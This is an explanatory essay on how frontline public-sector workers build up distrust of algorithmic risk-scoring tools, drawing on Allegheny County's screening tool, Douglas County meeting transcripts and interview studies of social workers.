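# Cumulative distrust of algorithmic tools among frontline public-sector workers

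## Frontline workers, their discretion and the tools they are given

Cumulative distrust of algorithmic tools is distrust that builds up in public employees as they repeatedly use software that scores or ranks the people they deal with. The phrase is a description, not an established technical term. These employees include child-welfare caseworkers, pretrial officers, judges, police officers and job counsellors, many of whom now see a score or recommendation when deciding about a family, a defendant or a jobseeker. Sometimes the worker's own reading of the case supports a different decision. One such disagreement may mean little, but a worker can encounter hundreds over a few years and may come to expect the tool to mislead, or may find ways to satisfy the requirement to use it while deciding as before.

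The standard account of frontline public-sector work is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of American schools, police forces, welfare offices and lower courts by the political scientist Lipsky. Lipsky called frontline workers "street-level bureaucrats", meaning public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, or room to decide a case by judgement where the rules do not settle it. A police officer decides whom to arrest and whose behaviour to overlook, and a teacher decides whom to suspend. Lipsky argued that such decisions add up to the agency's policy, whatever the legislature intended. *Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) gives the simple example that if officers do not ticket drivers who are slightly over the speed limit, the real limit is higher than the posted one.

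Lipsky thought legislators would mostly fail if they tried to remove discretion from these jobs, because the situations are too varied to script and the public wants a response to the particular person. No instructions could cover every hostile encounter a police officer faces. People want uniform sentences, but they also want the judge to notice what was unusual about an offence. Discretion also supports workers' self-respect and clients' belief that workers can do something for them, which Lipsky counted as a source of the welfare state's legitimacy. Adding rules does not reliably reduce discretion. The welfare regulations of the time were so long, and changed so often, that workers could only apply them selectively.

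Workers use this discretion while facing excessive caseloads, vague or conflicting goals, and information that is hard to get. In one court that Lipsky mentions, 72 percent of cases took a minute or less. A legal-aid lawyer responsible for 80 to 100 clients might be actively working for a dozen of them. Under that pressure workers develop shortcuts, often ones their managers have not approved, and they resist attempts to take them away. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule that limited applicants to places in the three housing projects with the most vacancies. Employees who disliked the rule read its exceptions generously and told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, and the plan failed. The rule was meant to promote racial integration, and the applicants whom the employees traditionally favoured were elderly, poor and white, so in this case discretion worked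 against integration. Managers of such an office have an obvious reason to want software that condenses a family's records into one number, but the workers who are given it have long practice in getting round instructions.

### One call in Allegheny County

A teacher in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, might call the county's child-abuse hotline about a pupil who often comes to school hungry. A call screener, who works for the county, takes the report and recommends whether to investigate it. (If the teacher calls the state hotline instead, its staff pass the details to the county.) The screener asks about the child, the adults allegedly responsible and the rest of the household, checks the names against official records and adds anyone the caller left out.

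State law requires the county to investigate every "child protective services" report. Neglect, truancy and parental substance use fall into a second category, "general protective services". Staff have discretion to investigate these reports or close them, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). Most referrals, the agency's word for reports, are in this second category. The department's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) counts 11,751 out of 15,768 in 2017. The county had 23 screener positions in 2019, and a typical referral took 30 to 60 minutes.

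The hungry pupil is a discretionary case, and the screener has to run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool before anyone can decide it. The county introduced the tool, which runs with one click, in August 2016. It is a decision-support tool, meaning software that gives a worker a score, category or recommendation but leaves the decision to the worker. The first version used more than 100 predictive factors for each child and drew on a data system that linked records from 21 sources, including child-welfare files, jail bookings and publicly funded mental health and addiction services. For the second version, in late 2018, the county dropped data on public benefits and most of the behavioural health records. It added birth records and, because screeners asked for it, the type of allegation in the current report.

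The tool estimates the probability that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years of the report. The developers analysed nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014 to find which features of a family's records had preceded removal. The first version also estimated the probability of a new report to the hotline within two years of a decision not to investigate. The county dropped that estimate, partly because repeat reports were less closely linked to serious abuse than removals were, and partly because screeners did not think the high-scoring cases warranted investigation.

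Screeners want to know whether a child is in danger. Removal is only a proxy for that, because it also depends on what investigators, lawyers and judges do. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the target as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", while the technical documents describe it as removal. A worker who wants to know whether a high score was wrong will get different answers depending on which description they use.

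The tool outputs a risk score from 1 to 20. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that each step corresponds to a twentieth of the distribution of predicted risk, so the score is a rank and not a probability. A score of 10 therefore does not mean half the risk of a 20. Removal is not certain even for children with the highest scores. In the county's historical data, about half of a group of these children entered foster care within two years if the county investigated, compared with one percent of the lowest-risk referrals. When a report involves several children, the screener sees only the highest score.

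The usual measure of how well such a tool ranks cases is the area under the curve, which was 76 percent for the second version. This means that if one child whom a judge later removed and one who stayed at home are picked at random, the tool gives the removed child the higher risk about three times in four. The ranking is useful to a screener with half an hour, but it leaves many individual cases in the wrong order.

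In Allegheny County, thresholds turn the score into a recommendation. Under the current rules, which the county's Department of Human Services described in an April 2024 review, a score of 18 or more with at least one child under 16 in the household puts the case under a "high-risk protocol". A score of 12 or less with every child aged 7 or over puts it under a "low-risk protocol". In both cases the screener sees the name of the protocol instead of the score, and the software pre-selects a decision to investigate or to close. For all other cases, the screener sees the score and no decision is pre-selected. The cut-offs are policy choices, and the county has changed them. In 2018 the low-risk protocol applied only to scores below 11 in households where every child was at least 12. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) found that the tool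 showed workers only the score or the protocol message, with nothing to help them understand it.

The screener now makes their own recommendation, which may go against the tool's, and passes the file to a supervisor. The supervisor can ask for more information or decide at once. A decision that departs from the tool's recommendation is an override. Supervisors often override the high-risk protocol, although they have to justify doing so in writing. From December 2016 to November 2018, when the county still called the top category "mandatory screen-in", it investigated only 61 percent of the referrals in that category. If the county investigates the pupil's family, the caseworker who visits them never sees the score.

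### How the tools developed

The case for using a formula alongside an expert goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting how people will behave or fare. In clinical prediction an expert weighs the information in their head, while in statistical prediction a fixed rule combines it. Meehl had only about 20 comparisons, and they favoured the rule. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's contribution, concludes that this finding has held up well. In a later preface to the book, excerpted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cited 136 studies, of which at most 5 percent favoured the clinician.

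This evidence is about as one-sided as any in psychology, but it is about predictions. A screener has to decide whether to send an investigator to somebody's home. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that this decision also depends on the staff available, whether the family has just been investigated, and what the caller said. A worker can therefore accept that the formula predicts better and still have reason to depart from it.

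Child-welfare agencies took up risk assessment in the 1980s, hoping to reduce bias and make decisions more uniform, according to *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022). The typical tool was a checklist. A worker rated the family on a few items, and the ratings determined a level of risk. About two thirds of American states use some version of Structured Decision Making, the best-known checklist. Checklists have to be short, many of their items are subjective, and busy workers fill them in wrongly. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* examined one of them, the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, and found that its ratings diverged significantly from the risks that caseworkers described in their notes. Still, a worker who dislikes a checklist's result can see which ratings produced it.

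This is harder with a machine-learned score, where a statistical procedure sets the weights. According to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), the Allegheny tool also uses far more features than most earlier instruments and fills them in automatically from administrative data. Such models can be much more accurate. In a Californian comparison reported in the county's 2024 review, 74.9 percent of the children whom a model of this type placed in its top 7 percent went into foster care, against 50.3 percent of an equally large group that Structured Decision Making rated riskiest. The researchers had also worked on the Allegheny tool, so they were testing their own approach. Allegheny's screeners had no assessment tool until 2016 and searched the records by hand, so they moved straight to a computed score without first using a checklist.

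The newest tools generate text or images instead of scoring people. Social Work England reports in *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* that this generative AI is now the most used type of AI in social work settings. One product, Magic Notes, records a meeting and drafts a transcript, a summary and a list of suggested actions. Eighty-five British councils were using it when Community Care published *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*. Workers using such a tool check the file for wrong sentences, which is a different task from deciding how much weight to give a score.

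### Why a person still decides

Even if statistical prediction is often better than human judgment, there are legal and moral obstacles to letting software decide. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with algorithmic support in child protection, notes that removing human oversight would violate legal requirements. Lipsky described the moral reluctance in 1980, writing that Americans were "not prepared as a society to abandon decisions about people" to machines.

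The practical argument for discretion is that workers have information the tool lacks. A screener told Kawakami and colleagues about a score that seemed high mainly because the inputs included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The workers overrode the score. In another case the score was low, but the workers sent the case for investigation because the caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting. Neither fact was available to the model. Alkhatib and Bernstein add that a person who meets an unfamiliar case can rethink the criteria before deciding it, whereas a trained model applies the boundary it already has and can change only afterwards, usually once somebody has noticed a mistake. Software can also malfunction. A fault in the early Allegheny system produced some wrong scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely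 to follow them.

These are good reasons to keep a person in the decision, but they leave open how often that person should overrule the tool. Allegheny County seems to have been ambivalent about this. It has always said the tool was not meant to replace human decisions, but its Department of Human Services reported in 2019 that its default settings had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model", and that it was considering a stronger approach for the highest and lowest scores. The arrangement works best if workers rely on the score when it is sound and disregard it otherwise. To do that, they need a fairly accurate sense of when the tool is reliable, and they form much of that sense on the job.

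Dividing the discretionary referrals of 2017 among the 23 screener positions of 2019 gives each screener around 500 a year, so a screener reaches the hundredth in about ten weeks. Much of the research, as Kawakami and colleagues observe, consists of online experiments in which crowdworkers perform simulated tasks. A participant in such an experiment typically sees only a few cases. Wildeman wrote in 2026, in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, that little is known about how street-level officials deal with risk scores. *Better Together?*, whose own evaluation ran for several years, calls for even longer studies. The first few cases cannot show what a screener thinks of the tool after the hundredth, or whether that opinion is any more accurate than the one they started with.

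## What cumulative distrust is, and how it differs from aversion, doubt and non-use

A screener who has dealt with five hundred referrals in a year has some expectation of the next score before it appears. Whether that expectation counts as distrust depends on how trust is defined. According to *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people rely on machines, the most widely accepted definition is from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995). They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them.

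Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from predictability and cooperation. A manager who always punishes employees for bringing bad news is predictable, and employees respond by withholding it. People also cooperate with colleagues they distrust, for example when a powerful boss would punish any betrayal. Similarly, a supervisor in Allegheny County who accepts a high-risk recommendation because rejecting it would mean writing a justification is cooperating, but may not trust the score at all.

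This definition applies to relationships with a party that has a will of its own, and a risk score has none. Lee and See's definition fits software better because it treats trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In frontline work, much of the vulnerability falls on people other than the worker. A screener may be blamed for a wrong decision that also harms a child. Trusting a decision-support tool therefore means being willing to rely on it when a wrong output could do harm.

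Lee and See distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. Beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes what a person intends to do, and whether they do it depends on circumstances. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on.

Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information on which people base their trust: how well the machine has worked ("performance"), how it works ("process"), and why somebody built it ("purpose"). Allegheny's screeners get no explanation of the scores, so they have little to go on except performance. Lee and See note that trust with a single basis can be volatile.

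### Whether distrust is only low trust

Most dictionaries define distrust as a lack of trust, but scholars disagree about whether it is. *Revisiting the Foundations of Organizational Distrust* (Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki, 2017) sorts their positions into three models. One puts trust and distrust at opposite ends of a single scale, so that losing trust is the same as gaining distrust. Another keeps the single scale but adds a neutral stretch in the middle, where a person is unsure. In this second model, distrust is an expectation that the other party will act against one's interests, and a person can lose trust without becoming distrustful.

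The remaining model measures trust and distrust on separate scales. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and distrust*, proposed that people can trust and distrust the same party at the same time. Guo and colleagues summarise the idea as a difference between hopes and fears. A caseworker might hope that a score will alert her to a record she has missed, and also fear that it will exaggerate the danger in any family with a long file. If the scales are separate, an agency could make its tool more useful without reducing her fear, whereas on a single scale anything that raised her trust would lower her distrust.

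The evidence that trust and distrust are two separate scales is suggestive, though little of it comes from government offices. Guo and colleagues cite one study in which education was associated with higher trust in society but had no significant relation to distrust, and a brain-imaging study in which trust and distrust activated different areas. The imaging result is weaker than it sounds, because different areas could respond to opposite ends of one scale, just as people sense heat and cold through different nerve endings even though temperature is a single scale. Wildman, Thayer and colleagues (2025), in *Interpersonal trust and distrust at work*, still describe the distinction as an unresolved controversy.

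Sitkin and Roth (1993), in *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic "Remedies" for Trust/Distrust*, distinguish reliability at a particular task from agreement in values. As Guo and colleagues read them, unreliability lowers trust, while a clash of values produces distrust. For example, people may rely less on a colleague who misses deadlines, but become wary of one who seems to want something different from the job. Sitkin and Roth argued that formal rules and contracts often fail to restore trust because they address reliability but not the disagreement about values.

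Both kinds of problem occur with risk scores. The Allegheny score that seemed too high because of an absent father was a failure of reliability. Using removal as a proxy for danger raises a question about the tool's purpose. The second kind of problem can arise without the first, as an Australian case shows. *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* (Smith, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026) describes how the revenue department of New South Wales automated the seizure of unpaid debts from bank accounts. Transactions rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018, and the process took no account of whether a debtor was vulnerable. The resulting complaints came from the public and not from staff, but better software for finding bank accounts would not have addressed them.

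However, Sitkin and Roth's distinction is probably too sharp. Guo and colleagues report an experiment with hypothetical online shops, in which extra features such as photography tips mainly affected trust, and basic functions such as working links on the payment pages mainly affected distrust. This supports treating trust and distrust as two scales. But a dead link is a failure of reliability, and it still made customers suspicious, presumably because they were about to hand over money.

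Repetition can also turn a complaint about accuracy into one about values. Lee and See point out that people infer how a machine works from its performance, and infer its designers' intentions from how it works. A screener who sees a high score for a harmless family may blame bad data. After twenty such scores, all for families with long records of using public services, she may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the tool penalises families for having asked for help.

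Distrust of a tool is a settled expectation that it will mislead the worker or work against the worker's purpose. A worker with no opinion of a tool therefore does not yet distrust it. Cumulative distrust requires only this distinction between distrust and the absence of trust, so it does not depend on whether trust and distrust lie on one scale or two.

### What makes distrust cumulative

A worker's distrust of an algorithmic tool is cumulative if it comes from their own encounters with the tool, grows with the number of those encounters, and remains after the faults that caused it are gone.

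The first condition excludes opinions that workers brought to the job or picked up from colleagues, although these can affect how they interpret the first few scores. The second excludes distrust caused by a single disaster. Guo and colleagues mention the boy who cried wolf as the familiar model of accumulation, since each false alarm makes the next alarm less believable. The story also illustrates the third condition, that distrust persists after its cause is gone, because the villagers go on ignoring the boy when there is a wolf. An agency could test for this by correcting the fault that produced most of the bad scores. If workers go back to using the tool as they did before the fault, they were responding to its quality at the time. If they still expect to be misled a year later, their distrust meets the third condition.

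That test separates cumulative distrust from calibrated doubt. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the tool is for the kind of case at hand, so a worker with calibrated trust will doubt a tool wherever it is weak. Lee and See add that good judgement of a machine is also specific, distinguishing between functions and situations. If a screener discounts scores that depend on an absent parent but relies on the others, her doubt is specific and may be accurate. If she comes to discount every score, her doubt has spread beyond the evidence for it.

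Lee and See use "distrust" for trust that falls short of what the machine can do, which makes distrust a mistake by definition. This definition fits risk scores poorly, because the worker and the agency may disagree about how good the tool is, and a worker's settled expectation of being misled can be correct.

The same difficulty affects algorithm aversion, which means preferring human judgement to an algorithm that performs at least as well. In the best-known experiments, people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. The term does not apply to a caseworker who distrusts a tool that performs worse than she does. Aversion also involves a comparison with people, whereas a worker can distrust a score and think her colleagues' guesses are no better.

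The remaining terms describe behaviour. Lee and See take "misuse" and "disuse" from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on automation when one should not. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to notice a navigation fault, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is rejecting what automation can do, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers. Automation bias is closely related to misuse. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as users deferring to a system's outputs "even when contradictory evidence is available".

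*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes calibrated trust as a state without misuse or disuse. This is a sensible goal for designers, but the absence of misuse and disuse does not show that trust is calibrated, because people can use a tool correctly for reasons unrelated to trust.

### Four workers

A judge who has never used risk scores refuses to look at them because he believes a sentence should depend on what the defendant did, not on what similar people did later. He objects on principle, and no number of accurate scores would change his mind. If the court makes him use the tool and he concludes from a run of bad scores that it is also inaccurate, he may develop cumulative distrust as well, and an observer would find it hard to tell the distrust from the objection.

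A pretrial officer often overrides a tool that estimates whether defendants will miss their court dates. She may think its estimates are excellent, but the law also requires her to consider whether a defendant threatens a particular person, which the tool does not estimate. Counting her overrides as distrust would be an error, because they reflect the difference between the tool's target and her legal duty. She could still come to distrust the tool if her managers treat every override as a failure, because the difference in aims that she used to accept may begin to look like a conflict.

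A caseworker follows the tool's recommendation nearly every time, so agency records would show him as a model user. But he expects the recommendation to be wrong because he has often seen it go wrong, and he follows it because disputing it takes an hour he does not have. Of the four cases, his is the clearest example of cumulative distrust, provided that his expectation has grown with experience and would persist if the tool improved.

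The fourth worker no longer opens the score. Over several hundred cases he has learned which features of a family's history raise it, and he now gives them similar weight himself, so his decisions still tend to agree with it. He stopped using the score because he had learned what he could from it. He would probably look at it again in an unfamiliar case, which a worker who expected to be misled would have little reason to do.

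Loss of novelty can produce the same behaviour with less learning. Workers pay attention to a new number on the screen for some months and then stop noticing it. They have not come to expect anything bad from it, and a reminder or a redesigned screen might revive their interest.

### Snow's interviews with social workers

Real workers are harder to classify. For a study published in 2021, Thea Snow of the Centre for Public Impact interviewed thirteen practitioners in children's services at four sites, one in the United States and three in Britain. They worked with three different tools: a dashboard that flagged children who met fixed criteria, a tool that produced risk scores for staff who screened reports of abuse, and one that wrote a two-page brief on a family. Each interview lasted about an hour and included three invented cases, so Snow could learn how practitioners would reason as well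 as what they thought of the software.

Snow sorted their approaches into three types. Nine of the thirteen combined the tool with their own judgement, meaning they were willing to reconsider a decision because of the tool. Snow calls this "artificing", after "satisficing", Herbert Simon's term for settling on a decision that is good enough. Five ignored the tool, which Snow calls algorithm aversion, and one deferred to it. The numbers add up to more than thirteen because two people showed signs of two approaches. Seven of the nine who used artificing also showed some bias in doing so, such as giving too much weight to a recent case, so this approach did not guarantee a sound decision.

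People who combined the tool's output with their own judgement tended to understand the tool better, admit that human judgement has limits, think that the tool added something, have a chance to influence it, and find that it mostly agreed with their expectations. The reverse tended to be true of those who ignored it. One believed that the score drew only on old records, when the data were updated regularly. Others assumed that software could not take account of written case notes, though both machine-learning tools did. Training does not seem to explain the difference, since people with the same training understood the same tool very differently. Years of experience made no visible difference either, but thirteen people are too few to reliably show one.

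The most telling comparison is between two users who knew that the dashboard's data were out of date. One had joined a pilot project to improve the data and kept using the dashboard. The other ignored it. She had complained repeatedly and seen nothing change, and she had gone to a school to discuss a child the dashboard had flagged, only to learn that the child was dead. Her distrust came from her experiences with the dashboard and seems to have grown with them, so she is the study's closest example of cumulative distrust. But nobody had fixed the data, so it is unclear from her interview whether she would still distrust the dashboard if they were fixed.

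Snow's category of aversion also includes people whose attitude had a different origin. Two of the five worked at sites where interviewees were not actively using the tool, so their answers were hypothetical. The five conditions may also be partly consequences of the attitude, because someone who has given up on a tool has little reason to find out how it works.

### Why no single measure captures it

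The practitioner whom Snow classed as deferring said early in her interview that even five risk flags would not guide her decision. Snow then described a child with five flags whom the practitioner had met and had no worries about, and the practitioner said she would investigate at once. Snow suspects that this was caution about risk more than faith in the dashboard. Either way, how she described herself in general did not predict her answer about a specific case. Interviews are the best source for why and when a worker began to distrust a tool, but they depend on memory and self-knowledge, and researchers can seldom conduct many.

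Researchers can use surveys to reach more people and ask them directly what they expect from a tool, but much depends on the wording. A single scale from low to high trust cannot detect a worker who has both hopes and fears, which is one reason for the separate scales of trust and distrust that Wildman and colleagues developed for relationships at work. A question about willingness to use a tool measures acceptance, and an employee who has no choice may well answer yes. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of what the public thinks of AI, nearly 60 percent of them surveys, and found that researchers often use "trust", "attitude" and "acceptance" interchangeably. Researchers who survey staff can easily confuse these terms too.

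Override rates come from real decisions, so they avoid the gap between what people say and what they do. But they combine how often workers disagree with the tool and how often they act on that disagreement. Two screeners could each override 5 percent of recommendations even if one disagrees with the tool in 5 percent of cases and always overrides it, while the other disagrees in 25 percent and gives way in four out of five of those. Telling them apart would require recording each screener's own assessment before the score appeared. Low rates are especially hard to interpret. Polish job counsellors hardly ever overrode the tool that sorted unemployed people into categories, but this does not establish that they believed in it.

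Researchers can also compare decisions before and after a tool is introduced, or over the following years. This shows whether the tool influences decisions, including in ways that no override form would record, but not why its influence is strong or weak. Judges in Virginia appear to have used risk scores less as time passed, which could be because they distrusted the scores, because the novelty wore off, or because they had already learned what the scores could teach them. Strong influence is also ambiguous, since a worker may follow a tool for fear of what will happen if they don't.

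Cumulative distrust is harder to measure than distrust at a given moment, because two of its three conditions concern change over time. The strongest test would be to ask the same workers at intervals how reliable they expect the next score to be, compare their answers with their decisions in cases of conflict, and continue after the agency had repaired a known fault. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust*, observed that most empirical studies instead take a "snapshot" of trust at a single point, which reveals little about how it grows or declines. Snow's interviews are also a snapshot, taken when none of the tools had been in place for much more than a year. Allegheny County's override figures cover a longer period but record decisions, not attitudes. It is unclear whether anyone has followed the same frontline workers' trust in a tool over several years.

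## What happens when the tool and the worker disagree

A conflict is a case in which the tool's output and the worker's own assessment point to different decisions. Most conflicts look alike in agency records, which show either a high score and a closed file or a low score and an investigation. But the field studies show at least five causes, and a worker who knows the cause of a conflict can better judge what it implies about the next score.

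### Five sources of conflict

The most familiar source of disagreement is information that the worker has and the tool lacks. Much of the evidence comes from Kawakami and colleagues, who spent about 37 hours at Allegheny County's hotline office observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The screeners described "retaliation reports", which parents in a custody dispute make against each other. Earlier reports raise the score, so the parents can push it up without any change in the child's safety. A screener who has talked to the people involved may recognise this. *Risk Scores for Long-Term Unemployment and the Assignment to Job Search Counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) found that job counsellors in Flanders also appeared to have valuable private information, in their case about jobseekers' prospects. This kind of disagreement need not harm trust much,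 because the worker can regard the score as a fair summary of incomplete records.

In other cases, the tool predicts something different from what the worker has to decide. Allegheny's screeners mostly want to know whether a child is safe now, while the score concerns removal within two years. One supervisor gave the example of a teenager who had been reported only for missing school but received a high score because of the family's dealings with public programmes. A screener raised the more basic objection that contact with the agency itself makes removal more likely, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". On that view, a high score partly predicts the agency's own behaviour.

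The same problem arises in Swedish job centres, where a tool estimates each jobseeker's chance of finding work and recommends support programmes for those with poor chances. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, points out that the people at highest risk of unemployment are not necessarily those a programme would help most. Even perfect predictions would produce the best assignments only if the benefit of a programme fell steadily as jobseekers' prospects improved. Caseworkers have to record a reason for certain deviations from the tool's recommendations, such as that the jobseeker has a good chance of finding work anyway. Those they left out of programmes for this reason found work more often than a random selection would have. Rambjer concludes that poor prediction cannot fully explain the deviations, and that caseworkers were partly pursuing other aims.

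Sometimes the tool appears to malfunction. A supervisor in Allegheny County ran it several times on what seemed to be identical information, and the score changed from 14 to 7. The supervisor could not find an explanation, though there may have been one. Kawakami and colleagues report that such experiences led some workers to regard the tool as hypersensitive or unreliable. An unexplained change like this casts doubt on all the tool's other scores, whereas a factor such as an absent father affects only one family's score.

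A tool's advice can also conflict with a worker's professional duty. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, studied a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest for eight months, attending 55 meetings and interviewing 20 staff. One of its tools was the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS). Caseworkers rate a foster child's needs, largely from behaviour over the past 30 days, and an algorithm converts the ratings into a recommended level of care. Its designers meant CANS to help plan services for the child, but the state also used it to set foster parents' pay, with higher rates for children with greater needs.

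Staff repeat the assessment every six months. If foster parents take a child to therapy and the child becomes calmer, the child's rating falls and so does the foster parents' pay. One supervisor called this "the complete opposite of what we want". Most of those interviewed also said that CANS conflicted with their training in trauma-informed care, which looks for past harm behind a child's behaviour and assumes that the effects of that harm can last for years. The lower rating may be accurate, since the child's behaviour has improved, but the caseworkers objected to the pay cut because it could break up a placement that was working. Many of them raised the ratings to prevent it.

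The caseworkers do not seem to have objected to scoring children in itself. The same agency used a tool based on trauma-informed care at every meeting that Saxena and colleagues attended. A team uses this tool to score the child's situation in seven areas and discuss how to improve it. The tool does not recommend a decision, so there is little for a caseworker to disagree with.

Finally, a score can come without a reason. An Allegheny supervisor described colleagues puzzling over a score of 19 when they saw nothing in the allegations to justify it, and a screener compared relying on the tool to "religious faith". The county had deliberately told workers little about the model because it feared they would manipulate the data they entered. The lack of a reason is a problem for public employees even when the score is right. Næsborg-Andersen, Hammerslev and Ullits note in *Decision-supporting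 algorithms in the public sector* that caseworkers must be able to explain their reasoning, while the algorithms they increasingly rely on prioritize output over reasoning.

Without a reason for the score, the screener also has trouble telling the other sources of conflict apart. She has to guess whether the 19 reflects a record she overlooked, a relative who has no contact with the child, or a software fault.

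### Forty-one meetings in Douglas County

Most research on such guesses relies on what workers remember afterwards or on the decisions they made. A January 2026 study by Martin Eiermann, Wildeman and two colleagues instead used verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings at the child-welfare agency of Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected maltreatment and decided whether each needed an investigation. The agency was running a randomised trial of a new tool, the Douglas County Decision Aide, so only some of the teams could see its scores.

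Like the Allegheny tool, the Decision Aide scores a child's risk of removal within two years on a scale from 1 to 20. It uses 460 pieces of information, mainly from child-welfare and public-benefit records, but not the current report or the parents' criminal records. Even among children who scored 20, only about 35 percent could be expected to be removed, compared with less than 5 percent of those who scored below 9. The screen showed these percentages next to the score.

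The teams worked in a fixed order. They looked up the family's history, read the new report and discussed it until they had an assessment. Teams in the treatment group opened the score only after that, and were instructed to consider it before making a final decision. An average referral took twelve minutes, including about three for the history, four and a half for the report and three for the initial discussion. This order protects against automation bias, since the team forms its own opinion first. But it also means that team members see the score just after they have reached an agreement, when changing their assessment would mean reopening the discussion.

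Caseworkers, like Allegheny's screeners, often guessed the score before they saw it. They expected a high score for a family with a long history and a low one for a family with none. One caseworker guessed 8, but the score was 15. After hearing that the family's history was "not too bad", the caseworker decided to "stick with 8". This was probably half a joke, but it shows how little weight the score carried.

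When the score matched the team's assessment, somebody said it made sense and the team went on to the next family. Eiermann and colleagues found no caseworker who questioned a score that agreed with the team.

Scores in the middle of the scale had almost no effect. Faced with a 12, one caseworker said, "That's a very neutral number for me", and another called such scores useless. The team had to choose between investigating and closing the case, and a middling score favoured neither. The percentages on the screen might have helped, because a team could have decided what probability of removal justified an investigation, but no team does this in the transcripts. Allegheny's workers had the same trouble with scores between about 10 and 14. Middling scores therefore seldom produced a conflict, but they also didn't give workers the help they would have liked with ambiguous cases.

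The team discussed the tool longest when its score contradicted their judgment. Caseworkers then looked for a reason the score was wrong, and Eiermann and colleagues sorted these reasons into three groups.

Some caseworkers thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's history. One team closed a case with a score of 19 because the family's earlier problems "are from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. Another team decided to investigate a case because a child had been injured in an altercation with the mother. A caseworker speculated that the score would have been 1 without the earlier records, because the tool had no information about the injury.

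Others thought the tool weighted particular risk factors too heavily, especially alcohol. Caseworkers gave little weight to a parent's drinking unless it endangered the child, for example if the parent drove drunk. When a report mentioned alcohol abuse but said the parents had been sober for two weeks, caseworkers thought the score was too high, "probably because of the alcohol".

The remaining explanations concerned context. In one case, caseworkers said the score reflected old allegations against a biological parent the child did not stay with overnight, when the relevant adult was a new step-parent. They justified closing four other cases by noting that the families were already in contact with social workers or that the parents had already been referred to a substance-abuse counsellor.

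After offering such an explanation, teams nearly always kept their original decision. Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations and found no significant association (coefficient −0.02, p = 0.72). The point estimate corresponds to about 2 percent lower odds of an investigation for each extra point on the scale, but it is not very precise. With a standard error of 0.04, the data are also compatible with a modest positive relationship, in which ten extra points would raise the odds by up to about 80 percent.

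The lack of a clear association between scores and investigations is surprising. If the teams' judgement and the tool both tracked danger to children, high scores would go with investigations even if nobody looked at the scores. The result suggests that the teams and the tool sorted families by different information, with the teams relying mainly on the new report and the tool entirely on the past. The coefficient is therefore weak evidence that caseworkers rejected the tool's scores. The transcripts are better evidence because they record what people said when they saw the scores.

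High scores changed only two decisions. In the first, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker urged the others to take the ambiguity seriously, since nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the second, the team planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the agency already had a case open for the same child. The score was 20, and a caseworker who no longer felt comfortable with the decision alerted the colleagues handling the open case. Both changes were towards more intervention, which fits the wider trial, where access to scores made teams slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases but no less likely to close low-risk ones.

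Eiermann and colleagues found that teams followed the protocol for consulting the tool, and that nobody in the transcripts argued that an algorithm had no place in the decision or treated it as a threat to their authority. They suggest this lack of principled resistance may be because the tool was new, or because child-welfare caseworkers tend to have short careers and a weaker position than judges. The caseworkers also knew that researchers would study the recordings, which may have discouraged open hostility. Still, their casual tone suggests that a tool can have very little influence on people who do not mind using it.

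### Credit and blame

The Douglas County transcripts suggest how disagreements with the tool could build up into distrust. The team takes a score that agrees with it as confirmation of its own reasoning and looks for a flaw in the tool when the score disagrees, so it never has much reason to question itself. A caseworker who reacts like this for a year will remember a long series of scores as either unnecessary or wrong, even if the tool was right as often as she was. The transcripts do not show this last step, because the researchers could not follow individual caseworkers from one meeting to the next.

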